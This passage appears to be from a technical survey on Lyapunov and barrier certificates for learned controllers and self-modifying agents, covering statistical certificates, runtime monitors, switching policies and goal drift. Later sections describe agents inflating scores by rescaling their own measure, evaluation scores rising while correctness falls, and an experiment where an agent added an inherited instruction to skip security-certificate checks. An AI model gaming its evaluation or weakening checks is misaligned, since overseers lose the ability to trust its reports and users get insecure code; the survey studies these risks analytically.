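As usual, the solver does not check a small ball around the goal, where Hu and colleagues use a quadratic Lyapunov function. The table gives the ball's radius in rescaled coordinates and the largest radius for which their local argument works.

| System | Samples | Noise in the data | Radius left out | Largest radius allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
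| Lorenz system | 300 | None | 0.1 | 0.828 | 8.3 |
| Magnetic levitation | 50 | None | 0.04 | 0.062 | 1.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 50 | Up to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.212 | 4.2 |

The local argument requires an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics inside the ball. Hu and colleagues use the highest value found at sampled points, but the true maximum could be higher, so this step is unproved. The allowed radius is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the last column also gives the safety margin. For the levitation system, the argument fails if the true curvature is more than about 1.5 times the sampled maximum.

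The samples in all three examples came from simulated equations whose terms were on the list. If a real machine's dynamics included a term missing from the list, they would fall outside the set of models that the proof covers. The proof also assumes that noise affects only the recorded data and that nothing disturbs the system once the controller is running.

### Statistical certificates

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) starts from known equations but does not check every state. It estimates the highest value of $\dot V$ in a region, excluding a small inner set certified separately. It runs many searches from random states, which move towards higher $\dot V$ with some random motion, then divides the results into blocks and keeps the largest value in each.

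Extreme-value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. Under the method's assumptions, the distribution has a finite upper endpoint at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, where $\mu$ is its location, $\sigma$ its scale and $\xi < 0$ its shape. The program fits these three parameters and resamples the maxima to get an upper confidence bound on the endpoint. It accepts the region if the bound is negative and the maxima pass a goodness-of-fit test.

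The reasoning holds only if the searches have run long enough to reach their long-run distribution, the blocks are large, and the peak of $\dot V$ is isolated, with no flat directions. In general, nobody can confirm the first condition from a finite run. If every search misses a narrow spike, like the one in the earlier policy example, the maxima they do find can still pass the fit test. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

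A confidence of 99% means that, if the assumptions hold, about 1% of repetitions of the sampling procedure would give a bound below the true maximum. It doesn't mean that $V$ falls at 99% of states or that 99% of runs reach the goal set. A formal proof covers every state in the region and doesn't depend on which samples the program drew. The search for the largest acceptable region repeats the test at several levels, and the 99% confidence applies to each test, not to the whole search.

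On a two-variable oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE accepted 83% using the same polynomial at 99% confidence, and 37% using its own simpler candidate. It also accepted a 500-variable system at a nominal 99.99% confidence within ten minutes, while the best competing method got no further than 20 variables. But that 500-variable system is linear, so solving the Lyapunov equation could have settled its stability directly.

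High dimension also makes the endpoint hard to estimate. In theory $\xi = -p/N$, where $N$ is the number of variables and $p$ is 2 for an ordinary rounded peak. With 500 variables, $\xi$ is $-0.004$ and the endpoint lies $250\sigma$ above $\mu$. A fitted value of $-0.005$ would lower the endpoint by $50\sigma$, which could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

### When the environment changes after certification

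A certificate's conditions each concern a single step, so a local change in the dynamics leaves most of them intact. Suppose the dynamics change only in a known set of states, and let $c$ be the lowest value of an ordinary Lyapunov function $V$ on that set. An agent that starts in the certified region with $V < c$ never reaches the changed states, so it keeps its full guarantee.

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, extend this to random systems with the reach-avoid certificates of Žikelić and colleagues. Those certificates are at most 1 at every start. If the certificate's lowest value in the changed set is $m \ge 1$, the agent enters that set before reaching the goal with probability at most $1/m$. Treating every such entry as a failure reduces the original success probability $\rho$ to

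$$\min\left(\rho,\ 1-\frac1m\right).$$

The method requires knowing where the change occurred, but not what it was. For a fixed certificate and policy, we can't prove a higher value without knowing more about the change, because the agent might get stuck in the changed set forever. If $m < 1$, the method recovers nothing.

In one example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a certified success probability of 0.88. An obstacle then appears in a third room, and the guarantee drops to 0.70 because the certificate is low there, with a minimum of about 3.3. The robot's normal route doesn't pass through that room, so the drop reflects a loose certificate as much as a real danger.

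In a longer task, the robot may be able to avoid the change by taking another route. Suppose it has a separate certified policy for each move between neighbouring rooms, and its planned route across the warehouse runs through a room with a spill. After updating each guarantee, the program finds another route with a success probability of at least $0.88 \times 0.84 \times 0.75 \times 0.62$, or about 0.34. Across seven possible locations for the change, Lutz and colleagues used VeRecycle to recover an average guarantee of 0.38 for the whole task. Refining the old certificates gave 0.42, and training new ones gave 0.20. Training one new certificate took an average of about 15 minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as VeRecycle took.

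The method fails if the dynamics also change outside the stated set. A slippery floor in one room fits its assumptions, but a worn motor does not, because it changes the dynamics everywhere.

### Language models as a source of disturbance

Some engineers now let a large language model choose the targets, limits or gains of a conventional controller. Du and Chan (2026) survey this work in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and propose treating the language model's errors as a disturbance. The language model returns settings $\theta = \theta^* + \delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal choice and $\delta$ is the error. If the controller's action changes by at most $L$ per unit of $\theta$, the error changes the action by at most $L\|\delta\|$. A fast inner loop that is input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to such changes then keeps the state within a bound that grows with $\|\delta\|$.

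This argument needs a uniform bound on $\|\delta\|$, at least with high probability. Du and Chan conclude that no current method reliably provides one. A language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its output probabilities don't reveal the error. Statistical methods can attach guarantees to some planning outputs, but they don't provide this uniform bound. The survey therefore presents the argument as a design template, and it finds almost no Lyapunov or ISS analyses of such systems.

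*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes how to train a small network to imitate a controller that plans ahead at every step. The designer first sets the largest allowed error in the action, makes the controller robust to errors up to that size, and then builds a network that stays within the limit. The error can be measured because the ideal action is a known function, but a language model interpreting an open-ended request has no such reference.

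Software can always impose a crude bound by rejecting settings outside a fixed range. If a heating controller accepts only targets between 15 and 25 degrees, the target can't be off by more than 10 degrees. That may be enough to prevent damage, but it doesn't prove that the room will get within one degree of the right temperature, because the inner loop settles just as reliably at a wrong target.

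### Watching $V$ while the agent runs

No finite observation can show that an agent will never converge, since it might still do so later, but a rise in $V$ can be detected immediately. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses this to check systems whose equations are unknown. Its monitor estimates $\dot V$ from successive states and flags violations of the decrease condition, which serve as new training data for the policy and $V$.

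If the certificate allows no disturbance and the measurements are exact, one rise in $V$ outside the goal set disproves the decrease condition for the real system. The cause may be a wrong model, a changed policy or an invalid $V$. The rise doesn't prove that the agent will miss the goal, but the operator can no longer rely on the certificate. A run without a rise doesn't show that the condition holds at states the agent hasn't visited.

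A certificate with room for error needs a different alarm, which should sound when

$$V(x_{t+1}) > (1-\kappa)V(x_t) + \bar w.$$

$V$ can rise while the assumptions hold and fall while they are broken. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\bar w = 0.5$, a rise from 3 to 3.2 is within the allowance, but a fall from 10 to 9.7 is not, because the next value should have been at most 9.5.

When the certificate promises only an average decrease, a single step proves little. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, accumulate evidence instead. Their barrier function $B$ is nonnegative and should never rise on average. After each step, the monitor multiplies a running score, initially 1, by

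$$1 + \lambda\bigl(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\bigr).$$

It sets $\lambda \ge 0$ before observing the step, small enough that the factor can't be negative. If the barrier condition holds, the score is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it reaches $1/\alpha$ during a run with probability at most $\alpha$.

For a 5% false-alarm limit, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If $\lambda = 5$ and $V$ rises by 0.02 per step, each step multiplies the score by 1.1, and the alarm sounds after 32 steps. A rise of 0.02 followed by an equal fall multiplies the score by $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so ordinary fluctuations don't build up. If $V$ should fall by $\varepsilon$ on average, adding $\varepsilon$ to each change gives the corresponding test.

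An alarm is evidence that the condition no longer holds, but it does not predict that the agent is about to enter an unsafe state. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and the agent may reach an unsafe state before enough evidence has accumulated to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues tested a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions, using the alarm to trigger a prepared intervention. This reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

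*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that looks for problems before a violation occurs. While the system runs, the monitor formally checks a barrier function over a region around the states the system could visit soon. This is much less work than checking the whole state space beforehand, but the assurance lasts only for that short horizon. An operator therefore needs a fallback that still works when the next check fails.

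## Agents that change their own policy or goal

A change in the environment or the agent can invalidate a Lyapunov certificate. Many agents retrain, switch controllers or rewrite their own instructions while they work. A certificate for the closed loop under one policy doesn't cover the closed loop under the next, and giving each policy its own certificate isn't enough to prove that an agent switching between them progresses toward the goal set.

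### Two certified policies that fail together

Suppose an agent has two policies, with closed loops $x_{t+1} = A_1x_t$ and $x_{t+1} = A_2x_t$, where

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first policy moves the state $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, 0)$ and then to the origin. The second moves it to $(0, 2x_1)$ and then to the origin. Each policy therefore reaches the goal within two steps from any start. Solving the Lyapunov equation gives each one a certificate, $V_1 = x_1^2 + 5x_2^2$ for the first and $V_2 = 5x_1^2 + x_2^2$ for the second. If the agent alternates between them, the path looks like this:

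| Step | State | Next policy | $V_1$ | $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | First | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | Second | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | First | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | (8, 0) | Second | 64 | 320 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | | 1,280 | 256 |

Each function falls by 20% whenever the agent follows that function's policy. However, the first policy lowers $V_1$ from 5 to 4 but raises $V_2$ from 1 to 20. The distance to the goal quadruples every two steps.

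### A shared function or slower switching

One remedy is a single function that decreases under every policy. If the 2s in the matrices were 0.9s, squared distance would decrease under both policies, and the agent could switch between them in any order. Perkins and Barto's pendulum agent was safe because all its control laws lowered the same $L$. *Stability of Reset and Impulsive Continuous-time Linear Switched Systems* (2023) notes that a shared function doesn't always exist. None exists for the matrices with 2s, because its bounded sublevel sets would keep the alternating path bounded, and that path runs off to infinity.

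The other remedy is to keep the separate functions and limit how often the agent switches. The time an agent keeps one policy before switching is its dwell time. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes each switch as injecting energy that the stable policies need time to dissipate. Suppose a switch multiplies the relevant function by at most $\nu$, and each step then reduces it by at least the fraction $\kappa$. A dwell time of $k$ steps is long enough if $\nu(1-\kappa)^k < 1$. In the example, $\nu = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, so this rule gives a dwell time of eight steps. Two steps are enough, because either policy brings the state to the origin in two consecutive steps.

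Sometimes the agent can also reset part of its state, such as a controller's memory, when it switches policies. If every reset makes the new policy's Lyapunov function start no higher than the old policy's ended, linear policies that are individually stable remain stable under any switching.

The agent doesn't have to wait the full dwell time after every switch. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) proves that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if it is slow enough on average. The condition allows at most $N_0 + T/\tau_a$ switches in any interval of length $T$, where $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for short bursts. For nonlinear systems, *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a value that guarantees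 stability as a minimum dwell time doesn't guarantee it as an average.

If the certificates are local, the state at each switch must also lie in the next policy's certified region. If the second policy's certificate held only where $V_2 \le 10$, for example, the agent would lose its guarantee at the first switch in the table.

### Treating the agent's changes as part of the state

In these examples, someone outside the system decides when to switch. When an agent decides for itself, its choices depend on what it observes, so they are part of the closed loop. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models this with an augmented state that contains the physical state $x$, the controller's parameters $\theta$, the index of the active controller, the arrangement of the agent's components, a description of the agent's goal, and its memory.

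They define agency as the authority to change these elements while running, and distinguish it from autonomy. A thermostat that runs unattended for years is autonomous, but it has no agency in this sense because its control law never changes. They describe five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

| Level | What the agent can change while running | Resulting system |
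|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed closed loop |
| 2 | Parameters and memory | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which prepared controller, tool or goal it uses | Switched |
| 4 | How its components connect, for example by adding a planner | Hybrid, with jumps in structure |
| 5 | Its goal and the design of its controllers | Hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts its parameters and switches controllers at the same time. Each controller $p$ needs a function $V_p(x,\theta)$ that satisfies four conditions:

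- $V_p$ lies between two fixed positive multiples of $\|x\|^2$.
- With $\theta$ held fixed, $V_p$ falls at a rate of at least $\gamma V_p$ under controller $p$.
- Changes in $\theta$ alter $V_p$ at a rate of at most $L\rho V_p$, where $\rho$ limits how fast $\theta$ can change and $L$ measures how strongly that affects $V_p$.
- At every state, no controller's function exceeds $\nu$ times another's.

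The parameters must also stay in a closed and bounded set. If $L\rho < \gamma$ and the average dwell time satisfies

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma - L\rho},$$

then $x$ converges to the origin exponentially.

The proof combines a fall and a jump. Between switches, adaptation can cancel at most $L\rho$ of the decay rate, so the active function shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma - L\rho$. Each switch multiplies it by at most $\nu$. After time $T$, its value is therefore at most

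$$\nu^{N_0}\exp\Bigl[-\Bigl(\gamma - L\rho - \frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a}\Bigr)T\Bigr]$$

times its starting value, and the condition on $\tau_a$ makes the exponent negative.

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and $\nu = 2$, an agent that doesn't adapt needs an average dwell time above 0.69 seconds. If adaptation uses half the margin, so that $L\rho = 0.5$, the threshold rises to 1.39 seconds, and at $L\rho = 0.9$ it is 6.9 seconds. Bursts of switching also raise the bound on $V$. With $N_0 = 5$, the bound is $2^5 = 32$ times as high as with $N_0 = 0$, although it still shrinks to zero.

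Eslami and Yu conclude that always choosing the controller that currently looks best can destabilise the system if the agent switches too often while its parameters are still changing. To prevent this, they propose a gap between the switching thresholds. The agent computes a score and switches to one controller when the score rises to $h$ and to the other when it falls to $-h$. If the score can change by at most $M$ per second, at least $2h/M$ seconds pass between switches. This minimum doesn't hold for a score that can jump, as a language model's rating might, because its rate of change has no such limit. A timer that blocks early switches ensures a minimum time between them for any score.

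Delay also reduces the margin. If sensing, reasoning and tool calls together take up to $\bar\tau$ seconds, a second result replaces $\gamma - L\rho$ with $\gamma - \beta\bar\tau$, where $\beta$ measures sensitivity to delay. With the values from the paper's simulation ($\gamma = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$ and $\beta = 2.5$), a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required dwell time from 1.30 to 2.20 seconds.

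### What the simulation supports

The simulation switches between two stable two-variable linear systems. Without delay or adaptation, the formula predicts stability for dwell times above 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu report an observed boundary of about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in a figure caption. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a boundary of 1.2 is consistent with it, but 1.35 would contradict it if the constants were valid.

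However, the constants are estimates from eigenvalues, and nobody has produced functions $V_p$ that satisfy the conditions with these values. The printed equations also contain a delayed term, which at zero delay adds to each system's matrix. Including it reduces the slower system's decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10, and the formula with the same $\nu$ would then require nearly eight seconds. The close match between prediction and observation may therefore be a coincidence.

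A further test combines switching, delay and adaptation. The decay rate exceeded their combined destabilizing effect by 0.217 in the case that converged and fell short of it by 4.662 in the case that diverged, so the test shows little about cases near the boundary. It also can't show what adaptation does, because the parameter $\theta$ doesn't appear in the printed equation for $x$. A shortfall doesn't prove divergence in general, because an agent can switch at any speed between policies that share a decreasing Lyapunov function without diverging.

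Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their constants may be hard to verify for complex decision processes such as those involving large language models. Someone would have to bound how fast such a model can change the controller's parameters and how much each change can raise $V_p$. The analysis also assumes no errors in interpreting language.

### A second theorem with conflicting conditions

Their second theorem is meant to cover all five levels at once. It groups the physical state and memory into $\bar\xi$, and the parameters and continuously changing design variables, including the goal description, into $\theta$ and $d$. Two of its conditions appear incompatible as printed. The first requires

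$$V_p(\bar\xi, \theta, d) \ge \underline\alpha\bigl(\|\bar\xi\|^2 + \|\theta\|^2 + \|d\|^2\bigr)$$

for some $\underline\alpha > 0$. The second requires $V_p$ to fall at a rate of at least $\gamma V_p$ while $\theta$ and $d$ stay fixed.

Suppose $\underline\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $d = 0$ and $\theta$ is fixed at 0.5. The first condition requires $V_p$ to be at least 0.25 at all times. If $V_p$ starts at 4, the second condition requires it to be at most $4e^{-t}$, which drops below 0.25 after 2.8 seconds. The same conflict arises for any nonzero fixed $\theta$ or $d$, so only an agent whose parameters and design variables are always zero could meet both conditions. The theorem's conclusion has the same problem, since it implies that everything the agent has learned decays to zero.

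The likely fix is to bound $V_p$ by the size of $\bar\xi$ alone, much as the first theorem uses $\|x\|^2$. The proof would then show that the physical state and memory converge, but not where the parameters end up. Proving that the parameters also converge would require measuring their distance from their intended final values and showing that adaptation reduces it.

### When the goal moves

Even the repaired theorem requires every policy to have the same goal, at the origin. Suppose instead that an agent on a line starts at 5 and moves one unit per step towards its current goal, which is 10 for four steps, then 0 for the next four, and so on. The agent moves from 5 to 9 and back to 5 repeatedly. Each step brings it one unit closer to its current goal, but it never reaches either goal.

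Each distance is a valid ranking function for its own goal, but when the goal first changes, the distance jumps from 1 to 9. No finite $\nu$ can bound such jumps at every position, because at position 10 one distance is zero and the other is 10. The dwell-time theorem therefore doesn't apply to any pair of policies with different goals.

A longer dwell time can still guarantee arrival at each goal in turn. On the stretch from 0 to 10, holding every goal for at least ten steps is enough. For an agent that approaches its goal without reaching it, a longer dwell time brings it closer. Take $\dot x = g - x$, where the goal $g$ alternates between 0 and 10 every $T$ seconds. After many changes, the agent's distance from the current goal just before the next change is

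$$\frac{10}{e^T + 1}.$$

With $T = 5$, it gets within 0.07 of each goal, and with $T = 1$, it gets within 2.69. *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) proves more generally that slow enough switching keeps the path within any chosen distance of a limiting set called the ideal attractor.

Fast switching has the opposite effect. With $T = 0.1$, the same agent ends up oscillating within 0.25 of 5. Some engineers use fast switching to hold a system at a point where no single policy would keep it. According to *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026), converging exactly to such a point requires arbitrarily fast switching. With a minimum dwell time, a designer can prove only that the state ends up in a region around the point.

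Proofs that allow arbitrary switching between goals also usually concern a region. Della Rossa, Egidio and Jungers (2022), in *Stability of Switched Affine Systems*, show that the analysis generally has to use a set with some volume instead of a single resting point. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) gives an example with three resting points in which one polynomial proves that the path stays bounded for every dwell time. This bound would rule out harmful states far away, but it doesn't show that the agent reaches any of the three points.

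A dwell-time limit can also make the region harder to describe. As Della Rossa and colleagues point out, even a stable system may have no forward-invariant set, because whether the state stays inside a set can depend on how recently the system last switched. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (2018) describes paths that start inside the final region, leave it, and then return for good.

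Arrival is provable if the number of goal changes has a limit. On the stretch from 0 to 10, let $k$ be the number of changes still allowed and let

$$W = |x - g| + 10k.$$

An ordinary step lowers $W$ by one. A step that also changes the goal can raise the distance to at most 10, but it lowers $10k$ by 10, so $W$ still falls by at least one. If the agent starts at distance 5 with three changes left, $W$ starts at 35, so the agent reaches the goal it has at that point within 35 steps. Without a limit on changes, the state and goal in the alternating example repeat every eight steps, so no function of state and goal could fall at every step.

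Agents built on language models can also lose track of a goal that nobody meant to change. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in their position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose a fast loop that keeps restating the original task and a slow loop that revises it only after sustained failure. This resembles imposing a dwell time on goals, but the paper doesn't derive how slow the slow loop has to be.

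### Progress from one version to the next

Each version of an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself can be treated as a state. A function of the version, such as its error rate, could then serve as $V$. The strength of the guarantee depends on how far that function must fall, who measures it and whether the agent can alter the measurement.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, give a rule with a definite fall. Let $R$ be a version's true error rate on data from a fixed source, and $\hat R$ its error rate on a validation set kept apart from training. The agent may adopt a new version only if it passes two gates:

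1. $\hat R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + m)$, for a chosen margin $m > 0$.
2. The new version belongs to a fixed family of models with limited complexity.

The limit on complexity makes it possible to choose $\varepsilon$ so that, with high probability, $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $R$ for every model in the family. Measurement error then accounts for at most $2\varepsilon$ of the measured drop, so the true error falls by at least $m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $m = 0.01$, the agent may adopt a version that cuts the measured error from 30% to 24%, but not one that cuts it only to 27%.

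Since $R$ can't go below zero, an agent with a true error of 30% can adopt at most 30 new versions under this rule. This is the counting argument used for ranking functions, but its conclusion is weaker here because $R$ falls only when a rewrite passes both gates. An agent that can't find such a rewrite keeps its current version, however poor. The rule therefore guarantees that rewriting ends, but not that the final error is low. Wang and colleagues separately bound the gap between the final version and the best model in the family, but that model may itself miss the target.

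The proof relies on a measurement that the agent doesn't control. Someone must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. If they are tuned on that data, the proof needs a fresh validation set or special safeguards. The limit on complexity is also essential, because if self-modification can make the models ever more complex, no amount of data guarantees reliable learning for every possible source. In the experiments, agents using the two gates accepted a few early edits and then stopped at a lower test error, while agents without them kept editing and did worse on new data.

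*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracks a quantity that should stay low rather than fall. Its Goal Drift Index compares an agent's current outputs with those of the initial model, weighting changes in meaning at 0.38, the distribution of outputs at 0.29, format at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. The program stops improvement when the index exceeds 0.44. The researchers learned this threshold and the weights from human-labelled examples.

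They applied this to an eight-billion-parameter language model that revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Quality scores rose by 18.3% on coding, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. The index averaged 0.335, and its average drift was slightly upwards, so it isn't a Lyapunov function. It is closer to a barrier function, but the program checks the limit during the run, without a prior proof that the agent will respect it. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%; its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second. Convergence here means that quality had almost stopped changing, which can happen far from a correct answer.

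The agent can't change the threshold, but it produces the text from which the program computes the index. The program would not detect a new goal that leaves this text unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the method can miss a fault already present in the initial model and may fail with deceptive systems.

### A derivative of capability

Chojecki's *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) comes closest to the usual Lyapunov calculation. Let $F(\theta)$ be the agent's score on a fixed set of tests. As the agent's parameters $\theta$ change, the score changes at the rate $\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\dot\theta$, which Chojecki calls the self-improvement coefficient. This is the Lie derivative of $F$ along the agent's updates, and it has the same form as $\dot V = \nabla V\cdot f$. If the highest possible score is 1, then $V = 1 - F$ falls whenever the coefficient is positive. A companion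 paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), interprets a coefficient near zero as a plateau and a negative one as degradation.

The agent doesn't see $F$ when it updates itself. It follows an internal verifier, such as a reward model or its own judgement of its answers. Let $a$ measure how well updates based on that verifier align with the direction that raises $F$. For updates of size $\eta$, Chojecki's sufficient condition for an expected gain is

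$$a > \frac{\eta H}{2}\Bigl(a^2 + \frac1{s_G} + \frac1{s_V}\Bigr),$$

where $H$ bounds the curvature of $F$, and $s_G$ and $s_V$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of generating answers and judging them. The derivation neglects any systematic bias in the updates.

If $\eta H = 0.2$ and $s_G = s_V = 0.5$, an alignment of $a = 0.5$ gives a right-hand side of 0.425, and the condition holds. If alignment falls to 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.416 and the condition fails. An exact judge, such as the rules of Go, would remove the last term and lower the right-hand side from 0.416 to 0.216. Averaging several judges also reduces the noise if their errors are independent, but copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

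An expected gain in one update doesn't prove that the agent will reach a target score, because the gains can shrink towards zero. The condition also fails wherever $F$ is nearly flat, because the gradient there is too small relative to the noise. The agent could therefore stall at a mediocre score.

Smaller updates can restore the condition as long as the alignment $a$ is positive, but they may not keep $a$ from falling. Chojecki suggests, as a heuristic, that $a$ falls in proportion to how far the parameters move, because the agent learns to exploit its verifier. If $a$ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches zero after five units, regardless of the size of each update. To make further progress, the agent needs a better verifier or new human data.

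### Proving each rewrite before making it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. The program, called a Gödel machine, starts with axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its initial code and a utility function, typically expected future reward. It rewrites its code only after proving, rather than measuring, that switching now has higher utility than continuing with the present code.

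Continuing includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite proved better than continuing is also better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true for the result to hold in the real world.

The theorem compares two choices at one moment. It doesn't require utility to rise over time or set a minimum gain per rewrite, so it doesn't bound the number of rewrites or prove that the machine reaches a goal set. A machine that finds no proof keeps its initial policy, and some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts rewrites proved to do no harm, so it could rewrite itself forever without improving.

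Unlike agents under the two-gate rule, a Gödel machine may change its own measure. It can replace its utility function if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. The proof has to account for all later rewrites the new function would permit.

### When the agent can change the measure

Without such a rule, falling numbers are weak evidence of progress. An agent whose error stays at 8 can report errors of 8, 4, 2 and 1 by halving the scale at each rewrite. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what the criteria measure. It also cites evidence that the scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness on external tests falls.

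Testing each new measure against the previous one helps, but small differences can compound. If every measure is within 1% of the one before it, the hundredth can differ from the original by a factor of 2.7. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this problem by always comparing with the initial model.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for conditions under which an agent's changes to its goals die out. The main tool is the contraction mapping theorem. If the first change has size 1 and each later change is at most half the size of the one before, the changes add up to at most 2. The goals therefore settle, though possibly on goals nobody wanted. Goertzel also considers agents that revise how they measure the size of a change, which brings back the problem of the shrinking scale unless something limits those revisions.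 Goertzel only sketches the proofs and describes the treatment as semi-formal.

A measure that the agent never alters can still miss a harmful change. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on an agent that could edit both its task-solving program and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters gave it a benchmark containing tasks with self-signed security certificates. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which later versions inherited. Those versions kept writing insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

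## What a certificate leaves unproved for open-ended agents

Every certificate relies on a description that someone wrote in advance, covering the state space, the goal, the dynamics and usually an end to the task. An open-ended agent can outgrow that description. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or programs. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended if its output is both:

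- **novel:** for every $t$ and every $T > t$, some later artifact $T'$ has a higher expected error, $\mathbb E[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$;
- **learnable:** seeing more of the history always lowers the expected error for artifacts still to come.

A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution. One that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

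The model behind a certificate, like the forecast of an observer who stopped watching at time $t$, uses no later data. Novelty means the model's errors keep reaching new highs. A certificate that allows for some error may still hold, because errors can keep rising without passing a fixed limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on never exceed 2. If the errors grow without limit, they eventually exceed any fixed allowance, and someone has to refit the model and prove the certificate again.

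One of Hughes and colleagues' examples is AlphaGo, the Go program, whose successive policies kept surprising experts who were learning from them. But the board, the rules and the winning condition never changed, so a single game fits a fixed description. The harder cases are agents whose tasks, tools or environment were not fixed when they were built. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places language models with memory and self-evolving agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

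The table compares two tasks that people might give such an agent.

| Assumption | Proving an unknown theorem | Running a company |
|---|---|---|
| The state space is fixed in advance | Holds: every text the prover could write | Fails when the agent adds products, tools or partners |
| Someone can test the goal on the state | Holds: a program can check a proof | Holds for a cash target, but not for "a well-run company" |
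| Someone can write down the dynamics | Holds for a search program with known code | Fails for customers and competitors |
| The task ends | Unknown until someone finds a proof | Fails: the work has no natural end |

### When the state space grows

Suppose an agent runs an online shop, and $V$ is the number of unshipped orders. Each day the agent ships at least five more orders than arrive, until none are left, so it clears a backlog of 60 within 12 days. On day six it opens a second shop, whose orders the state doesn't include. $V$ still reaches zero by day 12, but 40 customers of the second shop are waiting for their parcels.

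The new shop may also slow down the old one. If $z$ stands for the new variables, the closed loop changes from $g(x)$ to $g(x,z)$, and the proof still holds only if $V(g(x,z)) \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ for every value $z$ can take. In the example, this means that packing the second shop's orders must never cut the first shop's progress below five orders a day.

A designer could start with a state space large enough to hold anything the agent might add, such as every possible content of its computer's memory. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, note that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so a program could in principle check them all. But real machines have billions of bits, which gives too many states to check in practice, and this state space would still leave out the shop's customers.

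### When nobody can test the goal

The decrease condition applies at every state outside $G$, so checking it requires being able to tell which states are outside $G$. Some goals that seem to fail this test can pass it if the state includes more information. For example, "profitable for four quarters in a row" depends on the past, but adding a count of consecutive profitable quarters to the state makes it a property of the present state.

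"Customers trust the company" is harder, because no company record contains that fact. The designer has to use a measurable substitute, such as the share of customers who buy again, and the certificate then covers repeat purchases rather than trust.

### When nobody can write down the dynamics

A certificate can allow for uncertain dynamics, as long as $V$ falls at every possible next state. Suppose a company owes £100,000 and, in the model, repays between £2,000 and £20,000 a month. The debt is gone within 50 months. If the model also allows months with no repayment, the worst case is that the company never repays anything, so no function can prove that it ever clears the debt.

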